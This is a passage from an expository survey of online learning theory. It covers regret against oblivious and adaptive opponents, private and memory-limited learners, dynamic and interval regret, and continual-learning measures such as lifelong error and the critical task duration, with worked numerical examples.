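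This repair takes much more computation. Copy t has to process t − 1 rounds before its turn, so 10,000 rounds take about 50 million updates instead of 10,000. The learner must also store the waiting copies, or keep all the past data and train each copy from scratch when its turn comes. The repair also needs the full loss function in every round. In the bandit setting, where the learner sees only the loss of the choice it made, the waiting copies would not get the losses of their own choices.

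A learner that sees every loss function and has unlimited resources can thus keep an opponent from gaining anything by watching it. The proved gaps between oblivious and adaptive opponents come from limits that prevent the learner from using the copies.

### Limits on switching and memory

One such limit is on how often the learner may change its choice, since following a new copy each round can mean switching each round. For convex losses over T rounds with at most S switches, *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) cites optimal regret rates of √T + T/S against oblivious opponents and √T + T/√S against adaptive ones. With 10,000 rounds and 100 switches, these rates are 200 and 1,100, ignoring constants.

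Memory produces a sharper gap. Hedge stores a weight for each of its n experts, and Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, ask how well a learner can do if it can store only S numbers between rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, their answers are:

| | Oblivious opponent | Adaptive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Regret their algorithm achieves | √(nT/S) | the larger of √(nT/S) and √n · T/S |
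| Memory needed for sublinear regret | a power of log(nT) | about √n |

An earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on regret of √(nT/S) even with i.i.d. losses, so an oblivious opponent is no harder here than independent draws. Against an adaptive opponent, regret grows linearly with T when memory is less than about √n. Above that level, the known bounds don't match. Memory of √n/ε is enough for regret of εT, but the lower bound excludes only regret well below ε²T.

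In the proof of the lower bound, the opponent divides the experts into √n groups and hides good experts among them. A good expert has zero loss until the learner follows it, and then a loss of 1/2 for the rest of the current epoch, which lasts √n/10 rounds. All other experts have an expected loss of at least 1/2. To do well, the learner needs a new good expert in almost every round, so it needs on the order of √n of them, more than it can store. Finding them again within the epoch would require solving a communication problem known to be hard. Yet the learner can follow only about a tenth of the good experts in an epoch, so the best expert's average loss is at most 1/20. An oblivious opponent can't raise an expert's loss in response to the learner's choices, so a learner that found one good expert could stay with it.

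Peng and Rubinstein's algorithm for the adaptive case uses independent copies on a small scale. It divides a random sample of experts into groups, runs Hedge separately on each group, and follows a different group each day.

The memory a learner needs also depends on what the opponent can see. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) had already shown a gap between oblivious and adaptive opponents, but its adaptive opponent was stronger and could see the learner's current probabilities as well as its past choices. Sublinear regret against that opponent requires memory proportional to n, by Peng and Rubinstein's method.

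These are statements about growth rates, and the logarithmic factors are very large. The oblivious algorithm starts discarding experts only when it holds roughly log⁹(nT) of them. With a million experts and a million rounds, that threshold is about nine trillion, so the algorithm would never discard any.

### Private learners

A learner is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing the data of any one round multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, plus a small δ. Privacy with δ = 0 is called pure. With ε = 0.1, someone who sees all the learner's choices can barely tell whether a given person's data were in the stream. Independent copies are poorly suited to this requirement because each of the T copies publishes a choice based on the same data, and the privacy losses add up.

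Without privacy, the best possible regret with N experts is of order √(T log N) against all three kinds of opponent. With pure privacy, Asi and colleagues achieve √T log N / ε against oblivious opponents. Their algorithm is a lazy form of Hedge that keeps the same expert in most rounds. It redraws the expert just often enough that the probabilities in each round match Hedge's, up to a tiny error. Over 10,000 rounds, it redraws in at most about 2%. Each redraw reveals something about the data, so fewer redraws mean more privacy. But an adaptive opponent can exploit a random choice that the learner keeps for many rounds.

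Asi and colleagues prove that if there are at least twice as many experts as rounds, every purely private learner with ε ≤ 1/10 has regret proportional to T against some adaptive opponent. If a small δ is allowed, the same is true once ε falls to about 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. At that level of privacy, their algorithm's regret against an oblivious opponent grows only like T^(5/6), up to logarithmic factors.

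The proof uses a table of +1s and −1s with one row per person, in which some columns are constant (all +1 or all −1). Each column has two experts, one for each sign. In each round the opponent picks a random person and assigns a loss of 1 to every expert whose sign differs from the one in that person's row. The learner could guess the sign of one constant column and keep choosing that expert, which would reveal very little. So, as in the memory proof, the opponent makes each good choice bad once the learner has used it. After each correct guess, it raises the loss of both experts for that column to 1. To keep its regret low, the learner must then guess the signs of most of the constant columns, and its choices reveal more about the table than privacy allows.

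*Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (Asi, Raman and Saha, 2025) shows that the gap between adaptive and oblivious opponents also exists when the comparator may switch experts up to S times. Against adaptive opponents, regret is linear for ε up to about √(S/T) and can be sublinear above it. Over a million rounds, that threshold is 0.001 for one switch and 0.01 for a hundred, so a learner that must track more switches has to give up more privacy to keep its regret sublinear. Against oblivious opponents, sublinear regret is still possible at the threshold if S is well below √T, but the algorithm that achieves it is impractical because it treats every possible schedule of switches as a separate expert.

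When some rule in a class of finite Littlestone dimension d fits all the labels, an earlier private learner made on the order of log T mistakes against oblivious opponents, but its bound against adaptive ones was about √T. Li, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, achieve log T against both, which is the best possible dependence on T. The earlier gap was therefore due to the algorithm rather than inherent in the problem. The new bound is doubly exponential in d, though, so it is useful only for very simple classes.

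With a long list of experts, the gap remains even if one of them is perfect. In *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses*, Li and Ye (2026) achieve private regret of about √L* against oblivious opponents, where L* is the total loss of the best expert. They prove that regret of about √T is unavoidable against adaptive opponents, even when L* is zero. If the best expert loses 100 over a million rounds, these rates are 10 against oblivious opponents and 1,000 against adaptive ones, ignoring logarithms and constants. This doesn't contradict the log T result, because a list of N experts can have a Littlestone dimension as high as log₂ N, and the log T bound is then exponential in a power of N.

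### A network trained from one random seed

A neural network that starts from random weights and trains on a stream resembles the learner that drew U once and kept it. Its weights in round t depend on the starting weights as well as the data, so every prediction reveals a little about the seed. An opponent that sees the predictions may therefore know more about the next one than it could learn from past losses alone. The fresh-randomness reduction requires that this be impossible, so a regret bound that averages over seeds and has been proved only for oblivious opponents does not automatically extend to adaptive ones. This is an inference from the theorems, not a published result about networks. It also doesn't show that an opponent could exploit the seed in practice, since the reduction's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

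New randomness during training doesn't remove the problem. The random order of the examples in one round affects the weights in all later rounds, and a random choice of which examples to keep for replay can affect training for as long as they stay in the buffer. This doesn't matter if the data don't depend on the predictions, as with the pictures of cars and bicycles, but it could matter for a spam filter, because spammers can change their messages in response to its predictions.

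Some bounds for randomly initialised networks would hold unchanged against adaptive opponents, depending on what they guarantee. Suppose a theorem guarantees low regret on any given stream for 99% of seeds. The bad 1% may differ from stream to stream, so an opponent that works out the seed could steer towards a stream on which that seed fails. But if the same 99% of seeds do well on every stream, no stream will make one of those seeds fail, even if the opponent knows the seed. If training makes no further random choices, the network is a deterministic learner once the seed is fixed, so the bound holds against adaptive opponents too.

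*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) gives deterministic learners, which use no random seed, for data labelled by an unknown network whose neurons output only a sign. It bounds the number of mistakes under assumptions about how clearly the neurons separate the inputs. These bounds hold without changes against adaptive opponents, but the learners don't train a network by gradient descent. If the opponent may also give wrong labels, the learner has to randomise to achieve sublinear regret.

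For an ordinary network, the general fix would be to train a separate network from a new random seed for every round. Over 10,000 rounds, that means training 10,000 networks and using each for a single prediction.

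## Regret when the best answer keeps moving

Most data in continual learning don't react to the learner, but they do change, and a learner can then have low static regret and still perform poorly. In the earlier game of guessing numbers between 0 and 1, suppose the correct number is 0 for the first 5,000 rounds and 1 for the next 5,000. The best fixed guess is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 in every round and 2,500 in total. A learner that always guesses 0.5 therefore has zero static regret, even though every guess is off by 0.5.

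Follow-the-leader, which guesses the average of all past numbers, also has low static regret in this game. But after the flip, the 5,000 old zeros keep the average low, so it reaches only 0.5 by the end and the total loss is again about 2,500. Online gradient descent that starts at 0 with a fixed step size of 0.005 closes 1% of the remaining gap in each round after the flip, so its total loss is only about 50. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) uses essentially the same example to show that the best fixed choice can be worse than the best changing sequence by an amount proportional to T.

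### Dynamic regret and path length

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of choices u_1, …, u_T from W, one for each round:

Dynamic regret = Σ f_t(w_t) − Σ f_t(u_t).

If all the u_t are the same, this is static regret against that choice. No learner can have low dynamic regret against every sequence. If a fair coin decided in each round whether the correct number was 0 or 1, the sequence that matched every toss would lose nothing, while any learner would lose at least 0.25 per round on average. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore depend on how far the comparator moves in total, which is its path length:

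P_T = Σ ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖, summed over rounds 2 to T.

In the flip example, the comparator that plays 0 and then 1 has a path length of 1. The one that matches 10,000 coin tosses moves in about half the rounds, so its path length is about 5,000.

*Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) distinguishes "universal" dynamic regret, which allows any comparator sequence, from "worst-case" dynamic regret, where u_t is always the minimiser of that round's loss. The worst-case version is a poor target when the data are noisy. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) points out that the minimiser for a single i.i.d. example can be far from the minimiser of the expected loss, so a learner that tracks it will overfit. The sensible comparator for the coin tosses is a constant 0.5, which has a path length of zero, and a universal bound covers it as well as the moving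 comparators.

### What changes in the gradient descent proof

The static proof's inequality for a single round holds for any point of W, so we can use it with u_t in round t:

f_t(w_t) − f_t(u_t) ≤ (‖w_t − u_t‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u_t‖²) / 2η + ηG²/2.

With a fixed comparator, the distance terms cancel from one round to the next. Now round t ends with the distance from w_{t+1} to u_t, while round t + 1 starts with the distance from w_{t+1} to u_{t+1}. What remains between the two rounds is

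‖w_{t+1} − u_{t+1}‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u_t‖².

This is a difference of two squares, a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). By the triangle inequality, the two distances differ by at most ‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖, and they add up to at most 2D. The remainder is therefore at most 2D‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖, and all the remainders together are at most 2D·P_T. The D² of the static proof becomes D² + 2D·P_T, and so

Dynamic regret ≤ (D/η)(D/2 + P_T) + ηG²T/2.

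Orabona proves this bound in a more general form that also covers other ways of measuring distance. The step size that minimises it is η = √(D(D + 2P_T)/T) / G, which gives a bound of G√(TD(D + 2P_T)). With D = G = 1 and T = 10,000:

| Path length P_T | Best step size | Bound on dynamic regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.046 | about 458 | 0.046 |
| 5,000 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1 |

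The last row is uninformative because no learner's regret can exceed 10,000 here. The bound is sublinear only if P_T grows more slowly than T. No algorithm can do much better, because Zhang and colleagues prove that for any path length up to DT, some losses and comparators force regret of order G√(T(D² + D·P_T)).

In the flip example, D = 1 and G = 2. The static bound guarantees only that gradient descent's total loss is at most 2,500 + 200 = 2,700. The comparator that switches once has zero loss, so the dynamic bound guarantees a total loss of at most about 346 with the best step size.

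For classification, the guarantee can be independent of T. Sakaue and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes by the comparator's total surrogate loss (such as a smooth hinge loss) plus a term of order 1 + P_T. In one of their streams, the labels flip halfway through. If a linear rule separates each half with a margin, a comparator that reverses its weights at the flip has zero surrogate loss and a constant path length, so the expected number of mistakes stays below a constant however long the stream is.

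### Choosing a step size without knowing the drift

The best step size depends on the path length P_T, which the learner usually doesn't know. If the learner uses 0.01, the best step size for a fixed comparator, and the path length is 10, the regret bound is 1,100 instead of 458. If it uses 0.046, the best step size for a path length of 10, and the comparator doesn't move, the bound is 240 instead of 100.

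Zhang and colleagues solve this with Ader, an algorithm that runs several copies of gradient descent side by side, each with twice the step size of the one before. Ader plays a weighted average of their choices and updates the weights as Hedge does. Eight copies are enough for 10,000 rounds. The dynamic regret is of order √(T(1 + P_T)) for every comparator sequence at once. Not knowing P_T still makes the bound larger. Over the same 10,000 rounds, with a path length of 10 and losses between 0 and 1, Ader's bound is about 840. A refined version computes only one gradient per round, at the averaged point, and uses it for all the copies.

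### The variation budget

Path length describes the comparator. The variation budget V_T, which Besbes and colleagues introduced, describes the losses. It requires that

Σ max over w in W of |f_t(w) − f_{t−1}(w)| ≤ V_T,

where the sum runs over rounds 2 to T. Both quantities equal 1 in the flip example, but they can be very different. If the loss alternates between w² and 2w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the best choice is always 0 and its path length is zero, but over 10,000 rounds the losses change by a total of about 10,000. If the loss alternates between 0.001w and −0.001w, the best choice jumps from end to end and travels about 20,000, but the losses change by only about 20. As *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) notes, a limit on variation defines a different class of problems from a limit on path length.

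In the setting that Besbes and colleagues study, f_t is an expected loss, and the learner sees only a noisy gradient of f_t at its chosen point. Random differences between examples therefore count as noise and don't use up the budget. In a stream of K tasks whose expected losses lie between 0 and 1, only the K − 1 task changes count towards V_T, so V_T is at most K − 1. Besbes and colleagues compare the learner with the minimiser of each round's expected loss. They assume that the losses are convex with bounded values and gradients, that every minimiser lies some distance inside the boundary of W, and that the learner knows V_T, which is between 1 and T. The best possible regret is then of order T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3).

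Their algorithm restarts gradient descent after every batch of Δ rounds. The regret has two parts:

1. Within each batch, gradient descent has static regret of order √Δ, and there are about T/Δ batches.
2. The best fixed choice for a batch may be worse than the moving minimiser. If the losses change by a total of V within the batch, the first round's minimiser is at most 2V worse than the best choice in any later round of that batch. Over all batches, this adds at most 2ΔV_T.

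Shortening the batches increases the first part and reduces the second. A batch length of (T/V_T)^(2/3) balances them. For T = 10,000 and V_T = 10, each batch has 100 rounds. If D = 1 and the noisy gradients have length at most 1, the first part is at most 1,000 and the second is at most 2,000.

Most of this regret comes from the noise. A learner that saw each loss function exactly could play the previous round's minimiser, and by the argument in step 2 its regret would be at most 2V_T, or 20, plus its regret in the first round. The lower bound uses two nearly flat losses whose minimisers lie on opposite sides of an interval. A coin flip determines which loss is used in each batch, and the two are so similar that the learner can't reliably tell them apart from noisy gradients before the batch ends.

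Regret must grow linearly if V_T grows in proportion to T, as it does when new tasks keep arriving at a steady rate. If a task change moves the expected loss by 1 every 1,000 rounds, average regret is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants, and doesn't fall as the stream gets longer. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) studies such steady drift and bounds the excess loss in each round instead of seeking sublinear regret. All these results need convex losses. For non-convex losses, *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) limits the total change in the gradients instead.

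### How a learner discards old data

Restarting discards all the old data at once, while a fixed step size gradually reduces its influence. In the number-guessing game, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the influence of every past number by 1 − 2η each round. With η = 0.005, that influence halves about every 69 rounds. Besbes and colleagues show that a fixed step proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3) achieves the same rate as restarting.

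A step size of 1/(2t) in round t gives every past number the same weight, which turns gradient descent into follow-the-leader. This step size makes static regret logarithmic for the squared error, but it is also why the learner recovers so slowly after the flip. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that methods using the whole history can have linear dynamic regret even when the data change only mildly. To fix this, Xie, Zhang and colleagues multiply the weight of each past loss by a factor β < 1 in every round. They use an exact identity that expresses dynamic regret through discounted regrets, each measured against a fixed comparator, so tools made for fixed comparators also work for moving ones. Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks, also discounts past gradients, and earlier work connects it to dynamic regret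 in this way.

Discarding old data does not directly add to dynamic regret, because each loss counts only in the round when it occurs. But the right amount to discard depends on the drift. Suppose a learner chooses its batch length by assuming that the total variation V_T is 1, but the true value is T^(1/4), or about 32 over a million rounds. By Besbes and colleagues' analysis, its regret bound is then of order T^(11/12) instead of the T^(3/4) it would have with the right batch length, or about 316,000 instead of 32,000.

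### Curved losses

Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards, allow faster rates than general convex losses, as they do for static regret. Besbes and colleagues prove that the best rate for strongly convex losses with noisy gradients is √(V_T·T). For T = 10,000 and V_T = 10, this is about 316, compared with 1,000 for general convex losses.

In terms of path length, the rate for the squared and logistic losses is T^(1/3) P_T^(2/3), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension d. For T = 10,000 and P_T = 10, this is 100, compared with about 316 for √(T·P_T). Baby and Wang first achieved this rate in 2021, but their bound for general curved losses grows with d^(10/3). *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) reduces this factor to d, which for ten dimensions means 10 instead of about 2,150. Its learner keeps a probability distribution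 over all parameter vectors and mixes in a small share of the starting distribution after every round. This keeps any region's probability from becoming negligible, so the learner can return to a region quickly if the best answer moves there. The learner doesn't need P_T in advance, but it is slow to run. For linear regression, the computation in each round grows in proportion to T.

### Interval regret

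The restarting proof only needs low static regret within each batch. If a learner had low static regret on every interval of rounds at once, the proof would work for any batch length, without choosing one in advance. Interval regret, also called strongly adaptive regret, measures this. On an interval I, it is the learner's total loss over the rounds in I minus that of the best fixed choice for those rounds. The best algorithms keep it at order √|I| on every interval, up to logarithmic factors, where |I| is the number of rounds in I. Follow-the-leader does not meet this bound in the flip example, where its regret over the second half alone is about 2,500.

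Interval regret of this order implies dynamic regret of order √T + T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3) against each round's minimiser, up to logarithms, without knowledge of V_T. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) prove in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* that it does not imply the optimal √(T(1 + P_T)) against arbitrary comparators. They construct linear losses on a ball, and choices whose regret is at most √|I| on every interval I, for which dynamic regret is still of order P_T^(2/5) T^(3/5). Many researchers had expected the implication to hold, and Hazan's textbook describes interval regret as the more general measure.

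The difficulty comes from replacing a moving comparator with one that stays fixed on each of B intervals. The regrets on the separate intervals add up to about √(BT), which grows with B. Using fewer intervals lets the comparator move too far within each one for any fixed point to match it, and on a ball this adds an error of about (P_T/B)²T. For T = 1,000,000 rounds and a path length P_T of 10, the best compromise is about 100 intervals, where both terms are about 10,000, compared with an optimal rate of about 3,200. The ratio between the two rates grows only like (T/P_T)^(1/10), so it matters more for theory than for practice.

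For linear losses on a fixed set W, the implication holds when W is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, because a moving comparator is then a changing mixture of fixed corners. The set of probability distributions over experts is a polytope. The implication fails for sets with curved boundaries, such as balls.

Wang and colleagues also show how to make the argument work for every bounded convex W. They run the interval-regret algorithm on a ball with twice the radius of one that encloses W, and play the point of W nearest to the algorithm's output. They give the algorithm a substitute loss for which the regret in each round is at least as large as the real regret. The proof can then use fixed comparators outside W whose substitute losses are low enough to cancel the error from the comparator's movement. This method achieves the optimal dynamic regret up to logarithmic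 factors without knowledge of P_T, though with larger constants. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2020) had already presented a dedicated algorithm that keeps dynamic regret low over every interval.

### Predictable sequences

Two comparators with the same path length can be very different to follow. One that moves at a constant speed is easy to extrapolate, while one that changes direction at random is not. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, give bounds that depend on how well the learner can predict the next loss. Before round t, the learner uses the past to form a guess M_t of the coming gradient g_t. It takes a provisional step as if the guess were correct and plays the resulting point. Once it sees g_t, it goes back and takes the real step from where it stood before the provisional one. The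 static regret is then at most

D²/2η + (η/2) Σ ‖g_t − M_t‖².

This bound differs from the ordinary static bound only in that the squared error of the guess replaces G². With the best step size, it is D√E, where E is the sum of the squared errors. If D = G = 1 and every guess over 10,000 rounds is off by 0.1, the bound is 10 instead of 100. If the guesses are useless but no longer than G, each error is at most 2G, so the bound is at most twice the usual one. The learner can adjust the step size as the errors accumulate, so E doesn't have to be known in advance, though the constant in the bound is then slightly larger.

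The simplest guess is that the last gradient will repeat. Suppose the loss is w for 5,000 rounds and −w for the next 5,000, on an interval of length 1. With a first guess of zero, this rule is wrong only in the first round and just after the flip. The squared errors add up to 1 + 4 = 5, so the bound is about 2.2. Other guesses include the average of past gradients and, for seasonal data, the gradient from the same point in the last cycle. Rakhlin and Sridharan also show how to learn which of several prediction rules works best while using them. Some continual learning methods can also be read as forecasting future tasks rather than the next gradient.

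These bounds are for a fixed comparator, but they can be combined with path length. In the paper that introduced Ader, Zhang and colleagues describe a 2015 method by Jadbabaie and others that does this. Its dynamic regret against each round's minimiser is at most of order √((E + 1)(P_T + 1)), but the learner must be able to calculate E and P_T as it goes. *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* (2026) also combines gradient predictions with path length, for learners that see only the losses of the points they try, and its algorithm doesn't need to know P_T.

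## What continual learning is scored on: current performance or remembered tasks

Regret scores each prediction when the learner makes it, regardless of whether the learner could still make that prediction a week later. Much of continual learning research instead tests the current model on earlier tasks. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), for example, records a network's accuracy on each task just after training on it, and defines forgetting as the average drop in that accuracy after training on all the other tasks. If a network classifies cars with 90% accuracy before it learns bicycles and 60% afterwards, its forgetting is 30 percentage points. This measure leaves out the mistakes the network made while it was learning, which regret counts in full.

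### A stream on which the two goals conflict

Suppose each input x is +1 or −1, and the learner predicts wx, where the weight w lies between −1 and 1. Its loss is the squared error. In the first task, which lasts 5,000 rounds, the correct answer is x. In the second, which lasts another 5,000, it is −x. For either input, the loss is (w − 1)² in the first task and (w + 1)² in the second. A comparator that uses w = 1 in the first task and w = −1 in the second has zero loss.

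A fast tracker runs gradient descent from w = 0 with a step size of 0.05, which closes 10% of the remaining gap in each round. Its total loss is about 5 in the first task and 21 in the second, so its dynamic regret is about 26. But it ends at w = −1, where it gets every input of the first task wrong and its loss on that task rises from 0 to 4, the highest possible value.

A frozen model learns the first task the same way and then stops learning. It forgets nothing, but its loss is 4 in every later round, so its dynamic regret is about 20,005. If both tasks were twice as long, the tracker's regret would still be about 26, while the frozen model's would double.

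No single weight fits both tasks. The best compromise is w = 0, which has a loss of 1 per round on each. A model that also received the task's number as an input could fit both. Without that input, someone has to decide how much each goal matters. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) treats forgetting as a long-term constraint, so the model learns the current task subject to a limit on accumulated forgetting.

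### Average lifelong error

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a single objective for the learner, which is to maximise its average reward over an endless stream with a limit on computation per step. Under this objective, remembering an old task has value only if it helps with later decisions. A learner may even forget something it will need again, provided it can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a software engineer who forgets a programming language and relearns it for a year-long project.

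An average over an infinite stream ignores any finite stretch of it, so a learner that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps can still get a perfect score. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, therefore use a finite number of steps T and measure error instead of reward. Their average lifelong error is

ALE = (1/T) Σ E[ℓ(π_n, o_{n+1})],

where π_n is the model after n observations, o_{n+1} is the next observation, and ℓ measures the model's error on it. In the opposite-label stream, the tracker's average lifelong error is about 0.0026 and the frozen model's is about 2.

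If we subtract the lowest expected loss that any parameters achieve on the current task, lifelong error becomes average dynamic regret against the best parameters for each task. If the stream doesn't depend on the learner, the subtracted amount is the same for every algorithm, so algorithms rank in the same order on both measures.

The conflict between learning and remembering arises largely because computation is limited. A learner with unlimited time and memory could retrain a fresh network on all its data after every observation. With a limit, Kumar and colleagues argue, regret typically never vanishes, even if the environment follows one fixed rule. Their example is a sequence of bits in which each bit differs from the last with an unknown probability. With enough memory, a learner can estimate that probability and eventually predict as well as one that knew it from the start. A learner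 with only one bit of memory can't store both an estimate and the latest bit, so its predictions remain worse.

### Which streams ignore the learner

In the formalism that Lanzillotta and colleagues use, two random processes interact. The learning process produces a model from the history so far, and the model outputs an action. The environment process then produces the next observation, which may depend on all earlier observations and actions. In supervised learning, the actions are predictions, and the next observation doesn't depend on them.

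This makes the opponent oblivious, although the data can still depend on their own past, as tomorrow's weather depends on today's. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) calls the image benchmark CLEAR non-interactive for the same reason. CLEAR consists of internet photographs ordered by upload date from 2004 to 2014, and a network's predictions about the 2008 photographs don't affect the 2009 ones.

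In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions affect what it sees next. A robot that never reaches for a drawer collects no data about open drawers. The order of the tasks can still be fixed in advance, so the task sequence may be oblivious while the data within each task is adaptive.

Calling a problem supervised doesn't guarantee this independence. Kumar and colleagues use credit card fraud detection as an example of continual supervised learning, in which predictions don't affect the data. But they also mention that fraudsters may change how they evade detection. If fraudsters do this because the detector blocked their old methods, the data depend on its predictions, as with the spam filter.

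### Training on every task or only the current one

To find out when old data help, Lanzillotta and colleagues compare two extremes:

- Joint-task learning trains on a mixture of the current task and all earlier ones, weighted by their lengths. It amounts to replay with an unlimited buffer, and the model keeps its weights from one task to the next.
- Independent-task learning trains only on the current task and resets the weights to a new random start whenever the task changes.

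The independent learner and the joint learner make the same number of updates with the same batch size. The transfer efficiency of a task is the independent learner's average error on it minus the joint learner's, so it is positive when the joint learner does better.

Suppose that each learner would settle at a steady level of error if a task went on long enough. Its average error over a task of N steps is then that final level plus its transient error, which is the average excess over the final level while it is still learning. The instability of a task is the joint learner's final error minus the independent learner's. Subtracting one learner's average error from the other's gives

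transfer efficiency = −instability + (independent transient error − joint transient error).

In the second task of the opposite-label stream, the joint learner settles at w = 0 and the independent learner at w = −1, so the instability is 1.

Old data can speed up learning and still lead to a worse final model. Suppose the excess errors of the independent learner add up to 60 over a task and those of the joint learner to 10, while the joint learner's final error is 0.02 higher. Over 1,000 steps, the faster start is worth 50/1,000 = 0.05 per step, so transfer is +0.03. Over 5,000 steps it is worth only 0.01, and transfer is −0.01. The two learners break even at 50/0.02 = 2,500 steps, which Lanzillotta and colleagues call the critical task duration. In general it is

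N* = (independent cumulative transient error − joint cumulative transient error) / instability,

with all three quantities averaged over tasks of equal length.

The result holds only if average instability is positive and cumulative transient errors grow more slowly than N. If the joint learner's final error is no higher than the independent learner's, the formula gives no length at which old data must become harmful. The condition on transient errors is an assumption about how neural networks behave in training. Instability depends on the training method as well as the tasks. Lanzillotta and colleagues find that it changes greatly between two ways of scaling the same network's weights and learning rate.

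### Results on three benchmarks

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the two learners on three streams. They divided CLEAR into ten tasks in order of date. They built MD5 from five unrelated image collections (cars, aircraft, textures, food and pets), with the same 30 network outputs serving all five. MT10 consists of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or opening a window. The scores are average accuracy for images and average success rate for the robot:

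| Benchmark | Independent | Joint | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.465 | 0.681 | +0.216 |
| MD5 | 0.470 | 0.430 | −0.040 |
| MT10 | 0.514 | 0.274 | −0.240 |

The signs fit the theory, since old photographs of similar things are useful and pictures of cars help little with textures. On MD5, however, the estimated instability is only 0.017, less than half of the loss. If the two estimates are comparable, the rest must come from slower learning. The joint network splits each batch between old and new images, so it sees fewer images of the current task per update.

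The MT10 result is harder to interpret because the two learners don't train on the same data. The joint learner collected 100,000 simulated steps per training epoch and the other learner 20,000, although the joint learner had to divide its steps among all the tasks so far. It still did worse, and a few tasks account for most of the difference.

On CLEAR, Lanzillotta and colleagues also varied the length of the tasks:

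| Steps per task | Independent accuracy | Joint accuracy | Reported transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.465 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.713 | 0.151 |
| 9,000 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.11 |
| 12,000 | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.10 |

The advantage of joint learning shrinks as the independent network trains for longer. (The accuracies in the last row differ by 0.091, slightly less than the reported 0.10.) Lanzillotta and colleagues describe the decline as proportional to 1/N, but that would leave an advantage of only 0.054 at 12,000 steps. One likely reason for the slower decline is that the independent networks hadn't finished learning, since their test error was still falling at the end of every task, whatever the task length.

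None of the three benchmarks shows transfer changing from positive to negative as tasks get longer. On CLEAR, the instability is close to zero, so the theory predicts that transfer approaches zero without crossing it. On MD5 and MT10, transfer was already negative at the shortest task length tested. The evidence for this change comes from simulations of linear regression with drifting tasks, where it occurred close to the predicted task length.

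The comparison also combines the effects of keeping old data and keeping old weights, because the joint learner keeps both and the independent learner discards both. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the weights but trains only on current data, and it is the closest of the three to online gradient descent. Lanzillotta and colleagues leave the comparison with fine-tuning to future work, so the gain of 0.216 on CLEAR may come partly or mostly from keeping the old weights.

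### How many past tasks to keep

Any choice of training data implies a forecast of future tasks. Joint learning assumes that they will resemble the average of all past ones, and independent learning assumes that only the current task is informative. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose making the forecast explicit, an idea they take from Rakhlin and Sridharan's work on predictable sequences. Their simplest example, the window algorithm, trains on a mixture of the last W tasks and carries its weights over from one task to the next. It is equivalent to fine-tuning when W = 1 and to joint learning when the window is unlimited.

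For quadratic losses, they derive the best window from how far apart the best parameters of two tasks are, depending on how many tasks separate them:

- If that distance stays bounded however many tasks lie between, the best window is infinite.
- If the best parameters take a random walk, the best window is finite.
- If they move steadily in one direction, the best window is one task.

In the random walk, the best parameters move an expected squared distance of σ² from one task to the next. The average of the last ten tasks' best parameters has an expected squared movement of only σ²/10, so the learner has less to adjust at each change of task. But that average is also out of date, with an expected squared distance of 2.85σ² from the current task's best parameters. Averaging over a longer window of tasks reduces the movement but increases the distance from the current best. The adjustment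 matters most in short tasks, where it takes up a larger share of the time. In the simulations, the calculated best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 at ten steps, 2 at 100 and 1 at 1,000. With these windows, the algorithm matched or beat both joint and independent learning at all four task lengths.

The rule for the bounded case can fail when tasks are long. Suppose a fair coin decides every 5,000 rounds which of the two opposite-label tasks comes next. The best weights are never more than 2 apart, but a learner with an infinite window settles near w = 0 and loses about 1 per round. Fine-tuning with a step size of 0.05 loses about 21 each time the task changes, or about 0.002 per round on average. As with the critical task duration, a learner with enough time on each task does better without the old data.

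### When remembering pays

Retention is more useful when old tasks return often. If the opposite-label tasks alternate every 50 rounds, the fast tracker loses about 21 per change, or 0.42 per round. A learner that stored both weights and switched after its first mistake would lose 4 per change, or 0.08 per round. If the tasks alternate every 5,000 rounds, the losses per round are 0.004 and 0.0008, so memory hardly matters.

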